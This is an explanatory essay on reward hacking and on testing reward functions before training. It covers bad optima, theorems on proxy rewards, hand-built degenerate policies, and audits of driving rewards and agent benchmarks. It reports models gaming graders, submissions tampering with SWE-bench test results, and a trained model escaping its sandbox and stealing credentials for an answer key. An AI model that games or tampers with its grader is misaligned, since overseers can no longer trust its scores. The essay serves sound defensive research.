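# Testing reward functions before training by constructing bad policies that score high

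## What it means for a reward to have a bad optimum

In reinforcement learning, software acts, a formula or program scores what it did, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score is a proxy for what the designers want, and sometimes a poor one. A much-cited example is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most players think the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the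 wrong way along the track and never finished the race.

The boat followed a *policy*, which is a rule, possibly random, for what to do in each situation. A language model is also a policy, because it assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. The *return* of a policy is its expected total reward, often with later rewards counted for less. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write it as J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The *grader* is whatever assigns the reward. In CoastRunners it was the game's points counter, and for a model that writes code it is usually a set of tests. The points were a *proxy reward*, which is the quantity the grader computes, and finishing the race was the *intended objective*, which the proxy stands in for. A *degenerate policy*,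 such as circling the lagoon, scores high without doing the intended task, or while doing something clearly unwanted.

### The inequality

Divide the policies open to an agent into those that do the task acceptably and those that nobody wanted. The proxy reward has a *bad optimum* if

highest return among unwanted policies ≥ return of the best intended policy,

with both returns computed from the proxy. Ties count, because a training process that has only the score to go by has no ground for preferring the intended policy at equal return.

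The boat meets this condition because, as OpenAI observed, circling in the lagoon earned more points than completing the course normally ever could. Its higher score than human players would not be enough to show this, since people may race below the best possible standard. DeepMind (2020) traced the fault to the points for hitting targets, an extra reward of the kind designers add to make learning easier. Those points changed the optimal policy from racing to circling.

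Much of what people report as a broken reward is weaker than a bad optimum. If the lagoon had given only 80% of the reward for a good race, a bad policy would have scored well, but an agent that kept improving would eventually have had reason to leave. A grader that accepts a wrong answer has a *false positive* on that one input, whereas a return averages over every task in training. On a single pass/fail task, a false positive is enough to create a bad optimum, because a wrong program that passes all the tests gets the same reward as a correct one. Over many tasks it may not be enough. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, audited a grader of mathematics answers that accepted a single punctuation mark as correct on 63% of problems. A policy that always gave that response would average 0.63 per problem, well short of a policy that solved everything. But the model they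 later trained could initially solve only about 17% of the problems in their harder set, and compared with that, 0.63 is a very good score. Anyone who reports a bad optimum therefore has to say which intended policies they compared it with.

Published definitions use other criteria. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there is any pair of policies that the two rank in opposite orders. Their example is a house-cleaning robot. Suppose the true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, while the proxy gives 1 for each room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom gets more proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 against 1) but less true reward (2.5 against 3), so the pair is hackable. Yet there is no bad optimum, because cleaning all three rooms gets the most reward under both. If the proxy instead rewards only the attic, cleaning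 just the attic ties with cleaning the whole house for the highest proxy reward, so there is a bad optimum. Hackability is an easy condition to meet. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards avoids it only if one is constant or both rank every policy the same way.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formulates it, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is close to the inequality above. If "unwanted" means "worse than the reference policy", a hackable proxy has a bad optimum. The practical difference is that the inequality requires only a way to tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable, not a numerical true reward, which designers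 seldom have.

### Where the training signal comes from

Points in a video game are now an unusual grader. Most current work concerns language models, and four terms recur in it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has a program check each response and uses the result as the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a method that kept the training objective of earlier work but replaced the learned scorer with a checking function. The checks are often simple. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, lists unit tests for code, exact-match answers in mathematics and validators of output format. A reward can be verifiable even when its check is inadequate, since code can pass every test in a suite and still be wrong.

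Most such systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to turn the grader's verdicts into changes in the model. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, the *advantage*, determines how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that response. For groups of eight, Lyu and colleagues give the advantage of an accepted response as √(7(1−q)/(8q)), where q is the share of the group that the grader accepted. A lone accepted response gets about 2.5, and one of six accepted responses gets about 0.54. If the grader accepts all eight or none, the rewards are equal and the prompt provides no training signal. Because GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, not with the best intended policy, it can reinforce a degenerate response that a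 perfect solver would outscore, as long as the model's genuine attempts at the same prompt mostly fail.

A *reward model* scores results that no program can check, such as the tone of a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers train and use one. They start with a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences between responses, and train a neural network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then sample new responses and adjust the language model toward the ones that the reward model rates highly. In the standard form, the difference between two responses' scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one to the other. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". The reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so its scores for responses unlike those are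 extrapolations.

An *LLM judge* is a language model that developers prompt or tune to grade another model's output. In mathematics, it typically receives the policy's answer and a reference answer and checks whether they match. This helps when a correct answer can take too many forms for a rule to recognize. But the judge's input includes whatever the policy wrote, and even text that contains no answer can influence the grade.

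### What a demonstration has to establish

To show that a grader has a bad optimum, a tester has to produce a behaviour and show that it scores high, that it is bad by a standard independent of the grader, and that a learner could reach it. Testers write such behaviours by hand, create them by adding deliberate faults to correct solutions (the faulty versions are called mutants), or use a model to search for them.

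The score is the easiest part, but it has to come from the grader as training will run it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated auditor for agent benchmarks and requires each exploit to go through the benchmark's official entry point, using a default or minimal agent. An auditor who patches the benchmark first is cheating and learns nothing about the grader.

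Whether a high-scoring policy is bad needs to be judged independently of the reward. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 for patches that would pass the tests of real software-repair tasks without fixing the reported problem. Over three runs in which the model did not see the reference fix, 91 patches passed, and 28 of them were the reference fix. When a repair is small, the shortest way to pass the tests is to fix the problem. Counting every passing patch as an exploit, without comparing it with the reference, would have misclassified those 28.

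A patch can also differ from the reference without being bad. In a separate check of training data, Rajan found 169 accepted patches that behaved differently from the reference on an input described in the task. A language model reviewing those patches judged 60 to be wrong and 91 to have harmless differences, such as in ordering or formatting; the rest were unclear. Where there is no reference solution, one can ask whether the approach would work on unseen inputs or in a different evaluation environment. This is the definition in a policy document that *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) gave to its models. Lyu and colleagues used a rule-based answer checker that the policy never had access to, and it agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 responses.

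Reachability has a loose sense and a strict one. In the loose sense, the learner must be able to carry out the behaviour. Wang and colleagues allowed only information that a model can observe and actions that it can carry out during the evaluation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had made a similar point about reward models: a researcher can feed a network any input that fools it, but an agent has to find a way to produce that input in its environment. In the strict sense, the policy must also be likely to sample the behaviour, since training can reinforce only what the policy samples. When Lyu and colleagues trained a small model against the judge with the 63% error rate, without first teaching the model any of the empty responses, it produced 5 of them in 76,800 samples and no exploitation followed. A demonstration that meets only the loose sense shows that the reward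 is flawed, but not whether a given training run will find the flaw.

A single bad policy that scores high is enough to refute the claim that a grader rewards only good work. Confirming the claim requires showing that no such policy exists, and a search that finds none covers only the policies it tried. The result also depends heavily on the searcher. In Rajan's comparison, which used the same prompt and tests for both models, Claude Sonnet 4 found real exploits for 22.4% of 49 tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8% on average. The stronger model's three runs each broke 28 or 29 tasks but together broke 35, so even repeating an identical search turned up more. An empty search is meaningful evidence only when the searcher is at least as able as the policy in training, or when the policy space is small enough to search exhaustively or cover with a proof.

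### Why test before training

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out that an agent has no incentive to correct behavior caused by a wrong reward function, whereas ordinary robustness failures lower its reward and so give it a reason to improve. Habits learned from a faulty reward can also spread to other tasks. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security exercises, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key, while the model they started from never launched an unauthorized attack. They chose the environments for their flaws, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such behavior, but it is a strong reason to look for flaws before training.

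The alternative is to watch the model while it trains. For example, in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger, more expensive grader to recheck selected responses that a weak grader had passed during GRPO, and corrected the reward when the stronger grader caught an exploit. Monitoring has the advantage of examining what the policy actually does, whereas a test before training may turn up exploits that no run would find. But monitoring can catch an exploit only after the model has produced it, and Wang and colleagues add that detectors are unreliable and cost money on every run. Qi and colleagues recommend both attacking the environments in advance and monitoring training transcripts.

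### Exploiting a check and tampering with it

Some exploits leave the grader intact. One patch in Rajan's audit behaved correctly only for the literal file names in the tests, which ran as written but didn't check any other names. Other exploits interfere with the grading process itself. Wang and colleagues found that the software benchmark SWE-bench ran its tests in the same container as the submitted patch and trusted the reported results, which the submission could alter. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* calls the first kind reward gaming and the second reward tampering. Gaming calls for a more accurate grader, and tampering for better isolation of the software and hardware. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use "tampering" only for improper influence on the reward process and don't count gaming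 as tampering. Skalse and colleagues think the distinction is imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalize tampering if the state it reads records the effects. Their objection is fair in theory, but an engineer still has to know whether to write another test or move the tests to another machine.

### The adversary in the 2016 proposal

The idea of using an adversary to look for such errors goes back at least to Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They observed that a learning system is in an adversarial relationship with its reward function, and that the learner may be powerful while the reward function is static and cannot respond. Under the heading "Adversarial Reward Functions", they suggested making the reward function an agent too, one that would explore the environment for situations that the learning system rated highly and a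 human would rate low. This checking agent would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks.

Their proposal had the adversary respond to the learner. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* directed the adversary at the reward model itself, with agents trained to find its weaknesses and a person reviewing each failure before adding it to the training data. This might require more human labels than is practical. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) builds on this idea but searches for exploits in a separate stage. In that stage, a "Hacker" model learns to exploit the reward model while evading an "Auditor" that learns to recognize exploitation. The main policy then trains on the proxy reward multiplied by a power of the Auditor's confidence that the response is genuine. The Auditor stays frozen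 while the main policy trains, on the argument that ordinary training puts less pressure on it than the Hacker did. That argument holds for the kinds of exploit the Hacker found, but the Auditor has not been trained on the kinds the Hacker missed.

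## What theorems say about proxy rewards

Several theorems are about how far a proxy reward can differ from the intended one before optimizing the proxy does harm. Most start by describing a policy in terms of how often it takes each action in each situation.

### Visit counts

Suppose an agent moves among finitely many states and has finitely many actions in each. The *visit count* of a policy π for state s and action a is the number of times π can expect to take a in s, with later times discounted:

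F^π(s,a) = E[Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)],

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With γ = 0.9, a policy that takes one action in one state forever has a count of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 there and zero everywhere else. If that action earns a reward of 2, the return is 20. In general,

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · F^π(s,a),

summed over all pairs of state and action. Return is therefore *linear* in visit counts: each count contributes in proportion to its size, and the contributions add up. Return is not linear in the action probabilities themselves. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a hallway. If it tosses a coin once and then goes left forever or right forever, its visit counts are the average of those for "always left" and "always right". If it tosses a coin at every step, it wanders about, and its counts are quite different.

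Each policy can be represented as a point with one coordinate for each state-action pair, and a reward function as a direction in the same space. The further a policy's point lies in that direction, the higher its return. The points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. The best policy is the point in the polytope that lies furthest in the reward's direction.

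### The unhackability theorem

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards *unhackable* on a set of policies if the rewards never rank any two of those policies in opposite orders. The definition permits ties, so a proxy may give equal returns to policies that the intended reward ranks differently. One might therefore hope to find a proxy that is coarser than the intended reward but safe to optimize.

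*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) defines two reward functions as unhackable if no change of policy raises expected return under one while lowering it under the other. Its main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which is roughly a region where all the action probabilities can be changed slightly in any direction. The set of all stochastic policies is one example. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant, meaning it gives every policy the same expected return.

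The reason follows from linearity. Take a policy that gives every action some positive probability in every state. Its point is inside the solid, so a small enough step in any direction leads to another policy. Remove from each reward any part that adds the same amount to every policy's return (reward shaping theorems deal with changes of that kind), and let u₁ and u₂ be the directions of what remains, scaled to length 1. If the angle θ between u₁ and u₂ is not zero, a small step along u₁ − u₂ raises the return under the first reward and lowers it under the second, in both cases in proportion to 1 − cos θ. The two rewards avoid this conflict only if θ = 0, in which case they rank all policies identically.

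The argument doesn't depend on the task or on how carefully the proxy was written. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem using the slopes of the two returns with respect to the action probabilities. This proof doesn't require linearity, so it also covers an agent that trains in a learned simulator with the right reward but slightly wrong dynamics.

### Hackable, with a good optimum

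The theorem implies little about the optimum, as a one-step choice among three outcomes shows. The outcomes have intended values of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy values of 2, 1.5 and 0. With only one step, the visit counts are the outcome probabilities.

| Policy | Intended return | Proxy return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the first outcome | 2 | 2 |
| First outcome with probability 0.6, otherwise the third | 1.2 | 1.2 |
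| Always the second outcome | 1 | 1.5 |
| Always the third outcome | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards rank the outcomes in the same order, and the angle between the two directions is only about 16 degrees. The pair is still hackable, because moving from the 60% policy to "always the second outcome" raises the proxy return from 1.2 to 1.5 and lowers the intended return from 1.2 to 1. Always choosing the first outcome is best under both rewards, so the proxy has no bad optimum. A learner that can reach that policy and keeps improving its proxy return will end up there.

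If the proxy value of the second outcome varies and everything else stays fixed, the pair is unhackable only when that value is exactly 1. If the second outcome counts as unwanted, the pair has a bad optimum only when the value is 2 or more. At all other values, the pair is hackable but the optimum is fine.

### Finite sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies is finite, for instance because the agent cannot randomize, every intended reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Their proof gradually turns the reward's direction until it points the opposite way, which reverses every ranking. Two policies must have equal returns before their ranking reverses, so stopping at the first such tie gives a proxy with at least one new tie and no reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original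 statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With just two policies, for example, the first tie already makes the proxy constant.

A pair of rewards can also have a bad optimum without being hackable, as the house-cleaning robot shows. Suppose the intended reward is 1 for each of three rooms cleaned, while the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This pair is unhackable if the robot doesn't randomize. But cleaning only the attic and bedroom earns the same proxy reward as cleaning all three rooms, so the proxy has a bad optimum if a dirty kitchen is unacceptable.

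Once the robot is allowed to randomize, the two rewards can also rank policies in opposite orders. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half the time has a proxy return of 0.5 and an intended return of 1.5. Cleaning only the attic has a return of 1 under both, which is higher than the first policy's return under the proxy but lower under the intended reward.

*Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary by one of the paper's authors, acknowledges that the finite result probably has little practical use, because it essentially comes from perturbing the intended reward very slightly. For a tester, the result is more of a warning, because someone who compared only the three pure policies in the table would find that the proxy and the intended reward agree perfectly.

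### Are the policy sets too wide?

An obvious objection is that "all stochastic policies" includes many that no training run would visit, such as agents that act at random or do everything badly, and that it doesn't matter how a proxy ranks those.

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if we consider only policies whose return is within some ε of the best, however small ε is, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Their summary also includes policies sufficiently close to a given base policy, which roughly describes fine-tuning a language model with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The theorem applies to all of these sets because each contains an open region, and the step in the proof can be arbitrarily short.

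So narrowing the set of policies doesn't restore unhackability. But an arbitrarily small change in policy may produce an arbitrarily small disagreement between the rewards, and the theorem sets no lower limit on its size. There is an upper limit if the proxy differs from the intended reward by at most δ for every state and action, because a policy's two returns then differ by at most δ/(1−γ). If the proxy favors one policy and the intended reward favors another, adding the gaps for both policies shows that the two margins can't both exceed δ/(1−γ). With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the smaller margin is at most 1 on a scale that goes up to 100. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the gaps in the same way for faulty simulators, where errors compound and the limit can grow with the square of the planning horizon.

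Skalse and colleagues call their own definition of hackability "arguably too strict". Because the definition is symmetric, one elaborate behaviour with a high intended return and a low proxy return is enough to make a pair of reward functions hackable, even though a learner that follows the proxy is unlikely to find that behaviour. They also write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. I therefore think the complaint is valid against the more alarming interpretations of the theorem, but not against the theorem itself.

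### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a conclusion about the optimum itself, at the cost of stronger premises:

1. The world has L attributes that a person cares about, and more of each is better.
2. Attributes compete for limited resources, so only some combinations are feasible.
3. The proxy rewards increases in fewer than L of the attributes and ignores the rest.
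4. The agent pushes the proxy as high as it can go, or towards infinity if it has no maximum.

If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could reduce it further and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. The harm depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. The main theorem shows that the person's utility eventually falls below any given level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and the feasible states above any utility level form a compact set. Loosely, the compactness condition means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to produce this condition.

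"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can go below zero, and the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, it reaches 5 units of everything, where utility peaks at 20. An observer who checked at that point would conclude that the proxy was working well. But the system ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

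The result depends heavily on the fourth premise, but real training eventually stops. It also depends heavily on the assumption that the omitted attributes can fall a long way. In this example they stop at zero, which limits the damage. If a coding grader ignores readability, the code can become unreadable but little else is lost, whereas an agent with access to a production database can do much more damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the problem disappears if the agent holds the omitted attributes constant. Alternatively, if the agent wastes no resources, a person can keep changing the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, and utility will improve as long as some attributes matter more than others.

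### When optimization starts to hurt

The rise and fall in that example is a common pattern, often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Under this law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the pattern with the polytope of visit counts. A learner starts inside the polytope and moves in the direction of the proxy. If the proxy and the intended reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the intended return also rises at first. When the learner hits a face of the polytope, it has to move along that face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the intended return.

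The three-outcome example shows this. If the proxy value of the second outcome is raised from 1.5 to 3, the two directions are about 49 degrees apart. Starting from equal probabilities, where the intended return is 1, steepest ascent on the proxy reduces the third outcome's probability to zero and reaches probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 for the first two, which raises the intended return to 1.4. After that, the proxy can increase only by replacing the first outcome with the second, and the intended return falls back to 1.

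Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping before the intended return can fall. If the intended reward is known to be within an angle θ of the proxy, the learner should stop when the proxy return gained per unit of distance moved in visit counts falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector (again excluding the part that no policy can affect). Below that rate, the step is more than 90° − θ from the proxy's direction, so it would lower the return under some reward within θ of the proxy. In the example just given, the rule stops the learner exactly at the peak of 1.4.

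However, the rule can stop too early. With the original proxy value of 1.5, it stops at an intended return of about 1.57, although continuing would have reached 2. The paper found the same pattern in small artificial environments such as grids, trees and random transition tables, where the rule prevented every decline but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also requires knowing θ, and if the estimate is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

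In 19.3% of the same experiments' 30,400 data points with randomly drawn rewards, the intended return rose and then fell as optimization got stronger. A randomly drawn proxy and intended reward are hardly ever equivalent, so most of these pairs must have been hackable, yet about four fifths of cases showed no such decline. I wouldn't apply the percentage to language models, which have vastly more ways to act and rewards that aren't drawn at random. Karwowski and colleagues do cite the same rise and fall in language models trained against reward models.

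How bad the decline gets depends partly on the proxy's rare, large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where optimizing the proxy further is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution, and that long tails, in which extreme errors are not very rare, favour the strong form. This and other earlier work assumed that the errors were independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and find that when the goal and the errors both have light tails, dependence between them does not change the kind of effect.

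### Low error, high regret

Reward models raise a related problem, because developers usually judge them by their average error on held-out data. The quantity that matters after training is *regret*, the gap in intended return between the best policy and the one that training produced. A low average error does not ensure low regret, for the following reasons:

1. The average weights each response by how often it occurs in the data.
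2. A response that is rare in the data can have a huge error and barely affect the average.
3. Optimization looks for the highest score, however rare the response was.

Suppose a bad response makes up one-thousandth of the data. Its true value is 0, but the reward model scores it 1. The model scores everything else perfectly, and the best response is worth 0.9. The average error is only 0.001, but a policy that maximizes the score always gives the bad response and has a regret of 0.9.

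Let C be the largest ratio of how often a policy gives a response to how often that response occurs in the data, taken over both the chosen policy and the best one. Regret is then at most 2C times the average error. In this example C is at least 1,000, so guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would take an average error below 0.00005. If the policy can give a response that never occurs in the data, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, as *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) notes of its own regret bound. This applies to language models, which can write practically endless responses that are in no dataset.

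Coverage is also likely to be worst for bad responses. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) illustrates this with preference data that cover nearly optimal responses well and poor ones thinly, which leaves the reward model with little evidence about the responses it is most important to reject. Even a proxy that correlates with the true reward can have this problem. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that such a proxy can correlate with the true reward in the states a reference policy visits and diverge from it arbitrarily elsewhere.

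Training methods can compensate to some extent. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) recommends pessimism, which means ranking options by the low end of their plausible values. This prevents a poorly sampled option from ranking first because of a chance overestimate, and the data need to cover only the good policy one hopes to match. *Correlated Proxies* instead penalizes a policy when its visit counts differ from the reference policy's, and proves that this improves the true reward. Both methods keep the learner near the data, whereas a tester should look where the data are thin.

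### What to test for

Any given grader is almost certainly hackable, so a tester who reports only that adds little. The grader's owner needs to know which exploit exists, how much of the intended objective it sacrifices, and how easily the model in training could reach it.

The same grader can have a bad optimum for one model but not for another, depending on which policies each model can carry out. Suppose the first outcome in the table is a correct solution, the second a shortcut that the grader overvalues at 1.5, and the third a failure. A model that can solve the task at most 60% of the time gets a proxy return of at most 1.2 from honest attempts, so always taking the shortcut is a bad optimum among the policies it can carry out. A model that can solve the task 80% of the time gets 1.6 from honest attempts and scores higher without the shortcut. The two strategies score equally at a success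 rate of 75%, which a tester can calculate from the shortcut's score before training.

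## Policies written by hand to expose a reward

A theorem can show that a grader almost certainly has flaws, but someone still has to find them. The easiest way is to write down a few policies that nobody wants and calculate the reward each would earn. This requires no training, and if the reward is a formula, a pocket calculator is often enough.

### The procedure

1. Write out the whole task: what the grader pays for, when an episode ends, how long it may last, and how much later rewards count.
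2. Take each simple policy in the table below and compute its return, or run it through the grader.
3. Do the same for an honest solution, and for an honest attempt that often fails.
4. Look for a bad optimum, first against the best honest solution and then against the weaker attempt.

| Policy | Usual fault if it scores high |
| --- | --- |
| Do nothing | The grader checks that nothing went wrong, not that anything got done |
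| Always give the same answer | The grader hardly compares the answer with the question |
| Answer at random | There are too few possible answers |
| Output everything | The grader looks for the right answer and ignores the wrong ones around it |
| Repeat a paying step forever | Partial credit has no limit |
| End the episode early | Carrying on costs more than failing |

Even when no simple policy wins, the highest score among them is worth reporting, because an agent that scores below it has given no evidence of skill.

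### A circuit with a reappearing checkpoint

Suppose a race car can earn 1 point every 5 steps from a checkpoint that keeps reappearing. Crossing the finish line at step 20 gives a bonus of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a point 5 steps away is worth 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951.

A car that loops forever earns

0.951 + 0.951² + 0.951³ + … = 0.951 / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 19.4.

A car that finishes collects one point at each of steps 5, 10, 15 and 20, which total 3.5 after discounting. The bonus adds 10 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 8.2, for a return of about 11.7. Looping is therefore a bad optimum, even though the bonus looks large compared with the four points.

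At step 20, the car can either finish or keep looping, and looping from there is again worth 19.4. The bonus must therefore exceed 19.4 to make finishing the better choice. This threshold depends heavily on the discount, rising to about 199 at a discount of 0.999.

Policies that mix looping and finishing need checking too. Suppose there is no discount but a time limit of 100 steps. A car that loops until the last moment and then crosses the line earns 20 plus the bonus, while one that finishes at step 20 earns 4 plus the bonus, so no bonus is large enough to make finishing early the better policy. Testing only a car that never finishes would miss this, because that car earns 20 and a bonus of 17 is enough to beat it. Rewarding the checkpoint only once solves the problem in both versions.

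Even a large enough bonus works only if the car can usually finish. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus of 25, the car must finish about 78% of its attempts to break even, assuming a failed attempt earns only the checkpoint points and ends the episode.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of arithmetic to published research. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 closely. Even the first step of the procedure was hard, because only one of the 10 fully described its reward, discount, end conditions and step length. For the other nine, they had to write to the researchers.

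They propose eight sanity checks, each of which looks for a particular fault:

1. The reward pays for a style of driving, such as keeping to the center of the lane, with no assurance that this is harmless.
2. People agree that one drive is better than another, but the reward ranks them the other way round.
3. The reward tolerates more risk than people do.
4. Trained policies misbehave in a way that the reward encourages.
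5. The reward leaves out an outcome that matters.
6. It counts the same outcome twice.
7. The designers tuned it by trial and error until the agent performed well.
8. The publication omits part of the problem's specification.

Any of the first four is a definite problem with the reward, while the last four are warnings. Thirteen of the 19 publications had the first problem, rewarding a style of driving. One of them penalized every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

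For the second check, Knox and colleagues wrote two trajectories by hand, one in which the car stays parked and one in which it drives well for half the route and then crashes. Nine of the 10 rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. For example, the reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, gave 1 point per meter of progress and subtracted at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a one-kilometer route, staying parked scored 0, crashing halfway scored 501, and arriving safely scored 1,003.

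Arriving still pays best, so the CARLA reward has no bad optimum here for a car that can drive well. The fault matters for a car that can't. The third check measures it by finding the probability p of a safe arrival at which driving and staying parked earn the same:

return when parked = p × return for arriving + (1 − p) × return for crashing.

One publication describes training a car to cross intersections with a reward of 1 for crossing, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. Knox and colleagues estimate returns of −1 for staying parked until time runs out, −10.1 for crashing halfway and 0.8 for crossing. Driving and parking therefore have equal expected returns when the probability of a safe crossing is p = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.83, or about five safe crossings per crash. Since a crossing is about 20 meters long, the reward favors driving over parking as long as the car crashes less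 than once every 110 meters.

The strictest of the nine rewards put this point at 1.02 km per crash. By Knox and colleagues' estimate, that is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. (Their appendix prints a return of −515.71 for crashing under this reward, but the reward's formula gives about −2,342, and only the second number leads to 1.02 km.)

These figures assume certain speeds and route lengths, and they leave out discounting, although most of the publications used it in training. Neither simplification seems likely to explain a gap that large. For instance, applying the intersection paper's discount of 0.99 changes 0.11 km to about 0.14 km. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

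Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic penalty for crashing could teach an unskilled car never to leave its parking space, but they would still keep that penalty in the reward that defines the task. To get the car moving, they suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or giving collisions a low weight early in training and then raising it to its true value. A later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), found that researchers on autonomous driving still gave too little attention to designing rewards.

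### Agents that do nothing

With language-model agents, it is usually easier to run the simple policies than to calculate their returns. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran such policies on τ-bench, which tests whether an agent can serve airline or shop customers while following company rules. Its grader compares the company's final database with the expected one and, for some tasks, checks the agent's replies for required text.

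| Agent | Airline tasks passed | Retail tasks passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs the whole database | 40% | 9.6% |

The silent agent passed tasks in which the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome in those tasks is to leave the database unchanged, and the grader didn't check whether the agent had looked up the booking or told the customer anything. The second agent passed a few more tasks because the grader only searched its output for certain text from the database.

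An agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the agent that did nothing. Zhu and colleagues say the flaw overestimates performance by 38%, which is true of the agent that did nothing. But an agent that checks the booking and properly refuses the request has earned those points. For a capable agent, the result mainly shows that the useful part of the scale starts at 38% instead of zero. The flaw would be more serious if someone used the grader for training, because an agent that averages 35% could raise its score by doing nothing on every task.

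In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on τ-bench's retail tasks without calling any model. An empty run passed 5 of 115 tasks (4.3%), close to the earlier 6.0%. When they corrupted a database entry in one passing run and the final answer in another, the grader rejected both. Its weakness on retail tasks therefore seems limited to those that require no action. A developer could fix this by also requiring evidence that the agent had checked the rules.

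The same team found a much worse grader in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where an agent must collect trade records from an unreliable data service. An empty submission with tidy documentation scored 0.648 out of 1. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones. The grader compared the number of records with the number the submission reported, but never checked the records against the true ones.

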